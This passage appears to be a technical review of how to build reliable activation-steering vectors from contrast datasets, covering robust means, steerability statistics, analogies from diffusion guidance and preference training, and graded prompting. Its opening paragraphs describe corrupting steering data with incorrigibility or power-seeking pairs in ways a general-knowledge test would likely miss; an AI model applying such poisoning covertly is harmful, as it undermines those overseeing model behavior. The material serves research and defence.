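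Pairs for a different behavior did the most damage because they turn the vector, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two behaviors' vectors. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for incorrigibility had a cosine of −0.67. If the two vectors were equally long, replacing 20% of the coordination pairs with incorrigibility pairs would turn the coordination vector by about 13 degrees, and replacing 40% would turn it by about 42 degrees. With a cosine of 0.80, as between coordination and power seeking, the same replacements would turn it by only about 7 and 15 degrees.

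When the two behaviors pointed in roughly opposite directions, the corruption weakened the intended behavior and strengthened the injected one. When they were similar, the changes were smaller and sometimes improved steering toward the intended behavior, but the vector still promoted the injected one. In a minority of cases, the injected behavior did not increase in the two larger models.

Steering mostly still worked when 10–20% of the data was corrupted, whatever the kind of corruption. Corrupted vectors had little effect on scores on a 100-question general-knowledge test, so such a test would probably not reveal the corruption. Increasing the training data to 8,068 examples made the results vary less from run to run but did not remove the effects of swapped labels or opposing behaviors, because adding examples does not change the share that is corrupted.

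### What a robust mean repairs

An ordinary average gives every example the same weight, so a cluster of unusual examples can pull it away from the rest. Robust mean estimators are designed to limit this pull. Lee and Valiant's estimator, which worked best for Anderson and colleagues, starts from the ordinary average, identifies a central region of the data, and gives examples outside that region less weight the further away they are.

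When up to 30% of the data was corrupted with random text, this estimator produced a vector that steered as well as one from clean data. When labels were swapped, it came close to the clean result except at 40% corruption, mainly by restoring the vector's length. It also removed most of the damage from contamination by opposing behaviors, but it was unreliable when the contaminating behavior was similar to the target. For example, when power-seeking pairs contaminated wealth-seeking data, it treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to power seeking.

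Other estimators, including median of means and quantum entropy scoring, mostly performed like the ordinary average. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Robust means usually worked less well when applied to the pair differences than when applied to each side separately.

A robust mean can weaken a graded contrast. It helps when flattering answers make up 80% of one set and 20% of the other, because the minority in each set is the contamination, and giving it less weight widens the gap. When the shares are 95% and 60%, plain answers are the minority in both sets, and an estimator that discarded them completely would remove the contrast by leaving only flattering answers. The ordinary mean is the safer default when the contamination is deliberate.

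### Which contrasts steer reliably

Even clean contrasts differ in how well they steer. In Braun's experiments, steering moved about a third of test answers in the wrong direction, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would do well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. The other is separability along that vector, which Braun measures with the discriminability index:

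d′ = (distance between the two projected averages) / (typical spread within each side).

Datasets with higher values had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Changing the prompt format made little difference, and datasets that steered badly with one format usually steered badly with the others too. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behavior. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions on one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat.

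*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the finding to six models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the total variance on the two sides, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82. The paper also simulates intensity contrasts, in which both sides contain the target feature at an average strength near 3, with gaps from 0.2 to 1.8. Each run draws 400 pairs. When only the gap and the random draw varied, the ratio had a median correlation of 0.92 with how closely the vector matched the true direction. However, the other features in the simulation did not differ systematically between the sides. In real data, a nuisance property may also differ, which can raise the ratio just as a difference in the target can.

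The same statistics can help choose a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) computed d′ at 22 layers for five behaviors in three models. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions, and 90–100% in free text. An individual answer's position along the vector did not reliably predict whether steering would work on it in free text.

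A low d′ is less informative in a mixture contrast because both sides contain both kinds of answer. Even if flattering and plain activations never overlapped, d′ could not exceed 1.5 when 80% of the answers on one side and 20% on the other are flattering, or about 0.4 when the shares are 60% and 40%. This limit is the same at every layer, so it is still reasonable to use d′ to compare layers, but not to compare a mixture contrast with a clean one.

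The length of the vector is a poor predictor of how well it steers. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between raw separation and steering success across 50 behaviors (a correlation of −0.045). They also found that as they added examples, the difference between the two sides shrank while steering improved, and they recommend prioritizing more examples over the most distinct pairs. The difference shrinks because noise lengthens the estimated vector, and more examples reduce the noise. In the worked example with a gap of 0.2, the true vector has length 4, but the estimate has length of about 10 with 100 examples per side and about 5 with 800. Bas and Novak compared different behaviors, so widening the gap for a single behavior may still help.

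### Choosing a gap

Doubling the gap is worth as much as quadrupling the data, so a wide gap is preferable unless it brings in nuisance properties. The earlier example of answer length shows the trade-off: the clean sets had gaps of 1 in flattery and 0.8 in length, and the nearly balanced graded sets had gaps of 0.3 and 0.05. If both properties have vectors of length 20 and the noise is as above, the expected angles from the pure flattery direction are:

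| Examples per side | Clean but unbalanced | Graded and nearly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41° | 47° |
| 800 | 39° | 29° |
| 5,000 | 39° | 15° |
| 20,000 | 39° | 11° |

With fewer than about 340 examples per side, the flawed clean contrast is closer to the target. With more, the graded contrast is closer, and it keeps improving as examples are added, while the clean one barely improves. Accepting more imbalance to get a wider gap therefore makes more sense for a researcher with little data than for one who can easily generate thousands of answers.

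Some gaps are too small for any amount of data to give an accurate direction. In the earlier example, where the shift between sets is a tenth as long as the clean vector, the gap must be at least about 0.28 to keep the error below 20 degrees. In an intensity contrast, the gap is too large once the praise starts to read as sarcasm.

A researcher can check the noise without knowing the gap by splitting the examples at random into two halves, keeping matched pairs together, and computing a direction from each. If the two directions have a cosine of h, the direction from all the data has a cosine of about √(2h / (1 + h)) with the one that unlimited data would give. For example, a cosine of 0.44 between the halves implies a cosine of about 0.78 with the unlimited-data direction. Both halves contain the same nuisance properties, so the check measures only noise. Once the halves agree closely, balancing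 the two sets on those properties is a better use of effort than adding examples.

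## Matching the kind of flaw on both sides

Two sets of answers that match in length, topic and format can still give the wrong direction if they contain different kinds of the target behavior. Suppose the lower set praises users' poems mildly, which moves the average activation from a baseline b to b + e, and the higher set praises them heavily, which moves it to b + 2e. The difference is e, the direction of praise. Now suppose the higher set instead agrees with users' false claims, which moves the average to b + h. Both behaviors count as flattery, and a judge might well score the higher set above the lower one, but the difference is now h − e. Adding this vector would make the model agree more and praise less, so subtracting it to reduce flattery would make the model praise more.

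Both sides of a pair should therefore have the same kind of flaw, with one side having more of it. The clearest controlled tests of this come from outside activation research, in image generation and preference training. Methods in both fields subtract something worse from something better and move further along the difference, much as steering does. But these tests measure image quality or benchmark scores, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether a fixed vector represents a single behavior.

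### Guiding an image generator with a worse copy

A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network predicts what the clean image looks like. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, introduced autoguidance, which also runs a worse version of the network on the same input. If D1 is the better network's prediction and D0 the worse one's, the model uses

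D = D1 + (w − 1)(D1 − D0).

With w = 1, the result is the better network's prediction. A larger w moves the result past that prediction, away from the worse network's.

Suppose the better network's prediction is off by e and the worse network's by 2e. Then D1 − D0 = −e, and setting w = 2 removes the error. If the worse network is instead off by an unrelated vector h, the same setting leaves an error of 2e − h. When e and h are perpendicular, any w above 1 increases the error.

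Karras and colleagues tested this idea by damaging copies of a well-trained network. They applied dropout to some copies, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values, and added noise to the input images of others. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and the undamaged network scored 2.56.

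| Better copy | Worse copy | FID, better copy alone | FID, worse copy alone | Best FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |

Both copies in each row were damaged, but the difference between them was enough to restore the quality of the undamaged network. The best values of w were 2.25 for dropout and 2.00 for noise, close to the value of 2 that the algebra gives when the worse copy has exactly twice the error. When one copy had dropout and the other had noise, no amount of guidance improved on the better copy alone.

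The algebra is probably only part of the explanation. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) examines classifier-free guidance, a more common method in which the second prediction comes from a network that isn't given the prompt. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the recommended guidance strength increased the prediction error at every step, up to fourfold, even though guidance improves the images. Better images therefore don't prove that the difference points toward the correct prediction.

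### Real flaws are harder to match

Even an undamaged network has flaws from its limited size and training. Karras and colleagues guided such a network with a smaller one that had a sixteenth of the training, and FID fell from 2.56 to 1.34. Reducing only the guiding network's training gave 1.51, and reducing only its size gave 2.13. Using an artificially damaged copy of the main network as the guide did not help at all, presumably because the damage had little to do with the main network's real errors.

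One of their failed attempts shows that it can be hard to recognize more of the same flaw. Some networks store their numbers with reduced precision to run faster. Reducing the precision further did not produce a useful guide, even though it looks like more of the same flaw. Perhaps coarser rounding changes the errors instead of enlarging them.

In *In-situ Autoguidance*, Gu and Hou (2025) applied dropout to the same undamaged network, switching off some of its values. They argue that the resulting network must have the full network's weaknesses in exaggerated form. The FID was 2.57, against 2.56 without guidance, and a second image error score worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. Gu and Hou call this a strong baseline for a method that needs no second network, but neither score improved. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that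 parts of a network make the same errors as the whole, only larger. Gu and Hou's result suggests that this hypothesis needs checking for each way of weakening a network.

The counterpart in a language model would be to study spontaneous flattery by comparing it with instructed flattery. The earlier finding that spontaneous and instructed lies give directions about 60 degrees apart suggests the two kinds of flattery may not match either.

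*Neon* (2025) states the condition more formally. It trains an image generator further on its own images, which makes the generator worse, and then moves the original network's weights in the direction opposite to the change this training caused. This helps only if training on generated images pushes the weights against the direction that training on real images would push them. If both push the same way, moving away from the worse network does harm.

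Even when both models have the same kind of flaw, their predictions also differ in other ways. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that autoguidance amplifies every difference between the two predictions. Some of these differences are random, because separately trained networks start from different weights and see their data in a different order. Karras and colleagues advise making the quality gap large enough to outweigh these effects. The same advice applies to separately fine-tuned copies of a language model, because averaging over more prompts does not remove random differences between the copies.

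Other differences are systematic. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that 50–60% of the length of the difference came from a part that only lengthened or shortened the better prediction. This part over-saturated the images once w exceeded about 2, so the paper separates it from the rest. Researchers working with activations can similarly remove a nuisance property if they know its direction, but this also removes any part of the target feature that lies along that direction.

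*Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (Han, Zhang and Wang, 2026) comes closest to comparing a clean baseline with a graded one. Classifier-free guidance subtracts the prediction for an empty prompt from the prediction for the full prompt. Han and colleagues replaced the empty prompt with a degraded one that had lost its specific content but kept its overall context. In Stable Diffusion 3, FID improved from 35.69 to 34.05. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score on prompts that require telling similar things apart rose from 75.1 to 78.7. Their explanation is that two similar prompts share most of their components, which cancel out.

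The choice of which tokens to remove from the prompt mattered much more than the switch from an empty prompt to a degraded one. The FID was 33.89 when the tokens that carry specific content were removed first. With the same amount of degradation, it was 47.02 when tokens were removed at random and 50.73 when the least important ones were removed first. A baseline close to the original can therefore be much worse than an empty one if it differs in the wrong respect.

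### Learning from two weak answers

The same idea works during training. *SWIFT* (2026) trains an image generator to move away from a weaker network's predictions, so that it doesn't need the weaker network afterward. Preference training does something similar with text. It gives a language model two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

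Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on two poor answers can improve a model that already writes better ones, as long as one of the two is better than the other. They first tested this with a property that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 5.9 such sections on average.

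| Training | Average number of bold sections afterward |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections reduced its number of sections toward three. Training it to prefer three sections over two made it turn nearly every word into a heading. The preference pairs indicated that more sections were better, but not how many to use. Similarly, a contrast between activations that differ in degree leaves the length of the clean direction unknown.

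Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model itself scored only 57.5 and the 1.5B model 45.8. Training on Tülu's official preference data, which relies on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, gave a score of 63.0.

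They always preferred the larger model's answer without checking whether it was better. GPT-4o agreed with this choice in 80.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o was right, almost a fifth of the labels were reversed, which made the data equivalent to a mixture contrast with a gap of about 0.61.

Results improved as the quality difference grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. But training Tülu to prefer answers from Qwen's 72B model over those from its 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. Geng and colleagues observed that this training made both answers less likely, and they suspect that this is especially harmful when both are much better than Tülu's own. Subtracting average activations does not change the model, so it has no obvious counterpart to this failure.

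### Why the errors of weak teachers can cancel

To explain these gains, Geng and colleagues analyze logistic regression, a simple classifier that represents each model as a direction. A model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one, θ*. Two teachers label random examples, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. If θc is the direction of the better teacher and θr that of the worse one, both of length 1, the average training step moves the student along

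θc − θr = (αc − αr) θ* + (error of θc − error of θr).

Here αc and αr are the teachers' cosines with θ*, and each error is the part of the teacher's direction perpendicular to θ*. The first term points the right way whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are weak. Any error the teachers share cancels in the second term.

What remains of the errors is a problem mainly when it reinforces the student's own. Training improves the student if

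(αc − αr)(1 − α0²) > α0 × (overlap between the student's error and the remaining teacher error),

where α0 is the student's cosine with θ*. Unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so the overlap is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs meet the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must also stop before the remaining errors build up.

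The difference between two teachers can improve a student even if it is not a good direction on its own. In this example, the teachers' cosines with θ* are 0.59 and 0.31. If their errors are unrelated, the difference has a cosine of only 0.22 with θ*, an angle of about 77 degrees. If their errors point the same way and the weaker teacher just has more of them, the cosine is 0.89 and the angle about 27 degrees. Even the difference with a cosine of 0.22 can help the student, because the student's direction is already mostly correct and needs only a small correction. A probe or steering vector is just the difference, so matching the errors on both sides matters much more for activation directions than for preference training.

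### Which differences a model learns

Real models differ in systematic ways, such as how often they use bullet points. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) prove that if one model uses a formatting feature like this in a share p1 of its answers and the other in a share p2, the feature alone identifies the preferred answer with an accuracy of 1/2 + |p1 − p2|/2. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce it.

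Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to math problems. Given a random preferred answer and a random rejected one, it would rank them correctly 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. When they trained a 1B OLMo 2 model on answers from fixed pairs of models, its average benchmark score fell by 0.14 points. The score rose by 4.80 points when they instead used answers from many models that a judge had ranked.

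This contrasts with Geng and colleagues' success with fixed pairs, perhaps because the two studies trained different models on different prompts. When Curci and colleagues drew the answers from nine models without using a judge, three of the four models they tried improved, but less than they did with the judged data.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training worked better when the preferred and rejected answers came from the same model. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 56% of harmful requests after training on preferred answers from GPT-4o and rejected answers from Llama itself. It complied with 16% when Llama wrote all the answers and a separate scoring model picked the best and worst.

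Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a dataset that paired human-chosen answers with a model's own. Before any changes, the compliance rate was 51%. Matching the two sides' average length gave 49%, removing formatting artifacts gave 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt gave 53%. The sources must have differed in other ways that nobody had identified.

Using many sources keeps any one style from becoming associated with the preferred side, while using a single source removes differences between sources. A single source suits activation research better because the researcher usually wants a direction for one model.

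Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, asked which parts of a quality difference models learn from. A judge rated answers to math problems from 1 to 5 on five aspects: use of the given facts, overall strategy, logical flow from step to step, accurate computation, and freedom from irrelevant material. The rejected answers always came from a weak model, s1-3B. As Lee and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the preferred answers with stronger ones, all five differences grew:

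| Aspect | s1-7B over s1-3B | Nemotron-49B over s1-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logical flow | 0.96 | 2.08 |
| Use of the given facts | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| Overall strategy | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| Accurate computation | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Freedom from irrelevant material | 0.53 | 1.34 |

Using stronger models on the preferred side improved performance on science and coding problems, but every aspect changed at once, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

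Lee and colleagues tested correctness separately, using pairs of answers that both came from Nemotron-4B. Nemotron-8B solved about 71.1% of the math problems before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after, depending on the combination of correct and incorrect answers in the pairs. Training it to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. But some of the gain may come from preference training itself, since preferring one correct answer over another also helped, even though nothing in the design made the preferred answer better.

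Selecting pairs by a single aspect gives some evidence for the first explanation. Logical flow was the most consistently useful criterion. On hard math problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in any one aspect came within 0.65 percentage points of training on all 16,500. However, pairs that differ greatly in logical flow may also differ in the other aspects, so the model may not have learned logical flow alone.

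### Checking an activation contrast

A researcher can apply the same decomposition to a behavior before computing a direction. For flattery, they could rate a sample from each side separately for praise of the user's work, praise of the user as a person, and agreement with false claims. In a mixture contrast, each kind should make up the same proportion of the flattering answers on both sides. In an intensity contrast, the scores for each kind should rise by about the same factor, for example from 20 to 40 for praise of work and from 10 to 20 for agreement. If praise of work rises from 20 to 60 while the others stay the same, the direction represents praise of work, regardless of the total flattery score.

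The safest way to keep other differences small is to have one model write many answers under the same instructions, then sort them by score. If those answers rarely vary, the researcher has to change the instructions, and should then check that the stronger instructions produce more of the original behavior and not a caricature of it.

A classifier given only length and formatting can reveal whether style separates the two sides. It helps to run it on each subject area separately because, as Curci and colleagues point out, a small overall difference in style can hide large, opposite differences within subject areas. For example, one model may use more headings than another in math and fewer in code. These differences can cancel in a difference of means, but only if headings shift the activations in the same way in both areas. Wang and colleagues' attempts at repair demonstrate that the two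 sides do not necessarily match even when the classifier performs at chance.

When every way of creating the gap has its own side effects, combining several may help. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately on preference data from three pairs of weaker models, then merged the resulting weight changes. The merged model gained 6.8 points on reasoning benchmarks, 2.1 more than with the best single pair, which they attribute to the pairs teaching different skills. Averaging activation directions from several contrasts would help for a different reason. All the contrasts share the target feature, so the average keeps it while shrinking side effects specific to one contrast.

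## Grading a trait by prompt

The most direct way to get more or less of a trait from a model is to ask for it. A researcher can set flattery at level 2 out of 10 in one system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, and at levels 5 and 8 in others. This approach, called dose-response prompting, produces an intensity contrast with as many steps as the researcher wants. For a fixed number of answers, the extra steps make the direction noisier, but they can show whether the trait moves the activations along a straight line, which a comparison of two levels can't.

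### From graded prompts to a slope

The researcher writes several prompts for each level, because the wording of a single prompt would otherwise affect the direction. The model answers the same questions under every prompt, so topic doesn't differ between levels. A judge, usually another language model, then scores how much of the trait each answer shows. The researcher averages the scores and the activations at each requested level and fits a straight line through the averages.

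If level k has the average score s_k and the average activation a_k, and s̄ and ā are the averages over all levels, the direction is the slope

v = Σ (s_k − s̄)(a_k − ā) / Σ (s_k − s̄)²

This is ordinary least-squares regression, done separately for each number in the activation. It assumes the same number of answers at every level. The following example uses the three-number activations from before:

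| Requested level | Judge's average score | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (1.4, 3, 1.1) |
| 2 | 20 | (1.8, 3, 1.2) |
| 3 | 60 | (3.4, 3, 1.6) |
| 4 | 90 | (4.6, 3, 1.9) |

The average score is 45, and the formula gives (0.04, 0, 0.01) per point on the judge's scale. Over 100 points this is (4, 0, 1), the clean direction. Extending the line down to a score of 0 gives (1, 3, 1), the average for plain answers, even though every level contained some flattery. Scoring the answers can therefore recover the length and the baseline, which two unlabeled sets leave unknown, but only if the line stays straight down to 0 and a score of 0 means no flattery.

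With two doses, each score lies half the gap away from the average, and the formula reduces to

v = (a_high − a_low) / (s_high − s_low),

which is the difference of means divided by the gap in scores. With three equally spaced doses, the middle one has a weight of zero, so the slope again depends only on the two ends.

If the path is straight, the most accurate design puts all the answers at the two ends. Spreading them evenly over five levels takes twice as many answers for the same accuracy. A researcher who has already checked that the path is straight can go back to two levels.

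### Measuring the trait the model expresses

The trait level in a response may not match the level requested in the prompt. In the example, the measured level rises by 10 points from requested level 1 to 2 and by 40 points from 2 to 3. If the path is straight, regressing on the requested levels instead of the measured ones changes the length of the slope but not its direction. The measurements are more useful for checking whether the levels differ at all, whether they are in the right order, and where the path stops being straight.

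Asking the model to rate itself is a poor substitute for a judge. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared eight models' ratings of their own states, such as happiness and focus, with probe scores for the same states. They asked for a rating after each turn of 100 ten-turn conversations per model, without keeping the question in the conversation. Asking the question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous answer moved them just as much. Even when a rating was significantly and positively related to the probe score from before the question, that score explained only 2% of the variation in the rating on average.

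An outside judge makes errors too. Random errors shrink the slope without changing its direction. But if the judge gives longer answers higher flattery scores, a regression on individual answers will include length in the direction, even if answers are equally long on average at every level. Averaging within each requested level first avoids this, as long as length does not rise with the level.

### Predicting activations or predicting scores

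The slope formula predicts activations from scores. Some studies instead predict scores from activations, which gives a different vector. Suppose a trait of strength s adds s to the first number of an activation, and unrelated variation adds z to both the first and the second. The activation is then (s + z, z). The slope formula gives (1, 0), which is what the trait changes. A regression that predicts the score gives (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the unrelated variation. The second vector is the better probe, but steering with it would also lower the second number, which the trait does not affect.

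Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used activations to predict scores on the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. The ratings gave each character a score on every trait, and the model's explanations of its ratings served as a description of the character. Given each description, the model then answered the same ten questions in character. Averaging the activations of characters with the same score before fitting the regression made the directions more stable.

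The resulting directions cleanly separated adjectives that fit a trait from adjectives that describe its opposite. However, ten five-point items per trait allow at most 41 different scores, and each activation in this model has 8,192 numbers. Infinitely many vectors can fit so few points perfectly, and the software returns only one of them. The slope formula avoids this problem because it fits each number separately. Ridge regression is a compromise that penalizes large weights. As the penalty grows, its direction approaches the slope formula's.

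### The test for a bend

A researcher can test for a bend by comparing the direction from the low level to the middle level with the direction from the middle level to the high level. If the trait follows a straight line, the two directions are the same. Their lengths per point of the judge's scale may still differ if the effect levels off or speeds up along that line, but this changes only how far to steer.

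Suppose the most extravagant flattery in the table reads as sarcasm, and this raises the second number at level 4 from 3 to 5. The direction from level 1 to level 3 is still (2, 0, 0.5), but the direction from level 3 to level 4 becomes (1.2, 2, 0.3), about 58 degrees from the first. The slope through all four levels turns by about 28 degrees. Dropping level 4 restores the original direction.

Noise can make a straight path look bent, because both directions use the middle average, and any error in it is added to one and subtracted from the other. Suppose the path is straight, each step has length 10, and the activations have 4,096 dimensions with the same noise as in the earlier examples. With 200 answers per level, the expected cosine between the two directions would be only about 0.56. If the trait had no effect, it would be −0.5.

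The researcher can correct for this by splitting the prompts and questions into two halves, A and B, and computing both directions in each half. If d1 is the direction from low to middle and d2 the direction from middle to high, then

corrected cosine = cos(d1A, d2B) / √(cos(d1A, d1B) × cos(d2A, d2B)).

The numerator compares directions that have no answers in common, and the denominator measures how well each direction agrees with itself. In the example, all three cosines are about 0.55, so the corrected value is about 1, as it should be for a straight path.

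A straight path does not prove that the trait changes smoothly in strength, because the averages of a mixture contrast also lie on a line. The judge's individual scores distinguish the two cases.

### How closely activations follow the requested level

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used graded prompts to check directions they had found by another method. They built an interface that predicts a chatbot's personality from its system prompt, using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. For each of eight traits, they wrote five pairs of prompts, one requesting the trait and the other its opposite, and combined them with 40 questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers, discarded those that did not show what the prompt had requested, and took the difference of means over the rest.

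To validate the directions, they had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five system prompts at each of five levels, 25 per trait. They projected the activation at the end of each prompt onto the direction and fitted a line against the requested level. R² is the share of the variation in these projections that the level explains:

| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
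| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Karny and colleagues say the result for hallucination was weak because hallucinations are hard to produce consistently on request. They also suspect that the model's safety training made the directions for safety-related traits less accurate, because refusals left fewer usable examples.

The same group repeated the check on a larger scale in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with ten levels, ten prompts per level and 20 questions per prompt. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, including sycophancy. The first directions for sycophancy and toxicity had done poorly in validation, so the group generated five times as many answers and used a stronger judge. The two studies differ in model, traits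 and number of prompts, so it is unclear which change helped most.

Three people also rated 60 sampled prompts without knowing the intended level of the trait. Their ratings differed from the intended level by an average of 0.99 points on the 10-point scale. This confirms that the prompts conveyed roughly the intended level, but not that the model's answers matched it.

These fits are encouraging, but they don't establish that the activations follow a straight path. Both studies reported the fit at the layer where the average fit was best, which somewhat inflates the figures. Both also read the activation before the model began to answer, so a high R² may partly reflect how the model represents the request rather than what it then does.

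More importantly, R² measures only movement along the direction. For example, a path might run from (0, 0) through (1, 1) to (2, 0). The direction from the first point to the last is (2, 0), and the projections onto it rise evenly, so R² is 1 even though the path makes a right-angled turn in the middle. A researcher therefore needs the bend test even when R² is high.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, rely on straightness to measure a model's default personality. For each Big Five trait (with neuroticism in place of emotional stability), they record average activations under a prompt that promotes the trait, one that suppresses it, and a neutral one. They then project the neutral average onto the line between the other two:

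c = ((a_neutral − a_negative) · v) / (v · v), where v = a_positive − a_negative.

The estimated score is the negative prompt's judged score plus c times the difference between the positive and negative scores. With a negative score of 10, a positive score of 90, and c = 0.4, the estimate is 42.

This estimate varies less than the alternatives when the prompts change. For the extraversion of Qwen 2.5 7B, its standard deviation across ten sets of questions was 2.5 points, compared with 15.3 for scoring the model's open-ended answers directly and 10.5 and 12.8 for two standard questionnaires.

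A stable estimate can still be wrong. For the neuroticism of Llama 3 8B, the method gave 32 points, while direct scoring of open-ended answers gave 12. A bend, uneven spacing along a straight line, or errors by the judge could cause such a disagreement. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral activation may lie off the line if a trait's effect is curved. Their theoretical justification for the method assumes that trait scores respond almost linearly to small shifts in the activations, so it cannot show whether there is a bend. The length of the component of a_neutral − a_negative perpendicular to v would measure the bend directly.

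### When stronger words do not produce more

Intensity words are an unreliable way to set the levels. In Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the instruction that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, or more time by one of nine other degrees, and had to choose a share of their time. Each word had 30 runs. At the lowest randomness setting, the ten words produced only five different median shares:

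| Word | Median share |
|---|---|
| Moderately | 45% |
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70% |
| Drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The four weakest words produced about the same level of the trait, so they can't serve as four separate levels. "Moderately" produced less of the trait than "slightly", perhaps because it prompted the model to show restraint.

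The starting point often mattered more than the word. When the prompt gave a current share of 0% or 5%, strong words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. At a current share of 75%, all ten words produced 80%. Tabach measured numerical choices rather than activations, so the results apply to traits only by analogy. But many traits also start near their ceiling, such as the 24 that Qwen3-8B already showed strongly without steering. Prompting for more of these traits can have little effect, so the useful levels are those below the model's default.

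In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured the activations of 25 models that were asked to copy out a neutral sentence while thinking about a concept such as bread. They computed the direction for bread by subtracting the average activations for 99 unrelated words from the activations for a separate prompt, "Tell me about bread". In some instructions they asked the model to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, and in others to think about it "intensely".

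In most models, the projection onto the concept's direction rose with the requested intensity. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.70 in 19 of the 25 models and 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.35 and 0.38 in the two gpt-oss models. Each figure comes from the model's best layer. A rank correlation measures only the order of the levels, not their spacing or whether they lie along a straight line.

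The word "intensely" was less dependable. Compared with a plain instruction to think about the concept, it strengthened the concept in GLM 4.7 Flash, had no clear effect in Gemma 3 27B, and weakened it in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. In a model like Mistral, a researcher who assumed that "intensely" strengthens the concept would extract a direction that points the wrong way. The concepts were simple objects, and Kowalski and colleagues note that something like deception may behave differently.

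### What else rises with the wording

Even when stronger wording produces more of the trait, it usually changes other things too. Prompts for high levels contain words such as "extremely" and "always", and the answers may use more capitals and exclamation marks. Answers with more praise tend to be longer. The emotional tone also changes, so that extreme flattery sounds excited and extreme toxicity sounds angry. For harmful traits, the model may refuse more often at the top levels.

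A sudden rise in refusals would bend the path of the activations, but emphasis, length and tone can change steadily along with the trait. If length shifts the activations at right angles to the trait and half as far, the fitted slope is about 27 degrees off the trait's direction at every level. The path is still straight, so the fit can be excellent.

A study of medical text shows that a good fit can mislead. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) collected 20,611 medical claims, each graded on a four-level scale, from very low to high, for the strength of the evidence behind it. The grades describe existing texts rather than levels requested in a prompt, but the task is still to find a direction from ordered levels.

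A classifier recovered the grade from the activations of all 22 models, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A classifier given only the words and letter sequences in the claims scored 78.9, and adding the activations did not improve its score for any model. Most claims with the lowest grade came from a single database, so vocabulary and source varied with the grade. When the classifier was trained on two grading systems and tested on the third, its score fell to 52.0.

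Tayebi Arasteh fitted a single grade direction by ridge regression and used it to steer six models. The direction changed stated certainty more than a random direction did in only three of the models. A researcher with graded prompts can also train a classifier on the words of the answers alone. If it predicts the level as well as a classifier trained on the activations, the direction may represent vocabulary rather than the trait.

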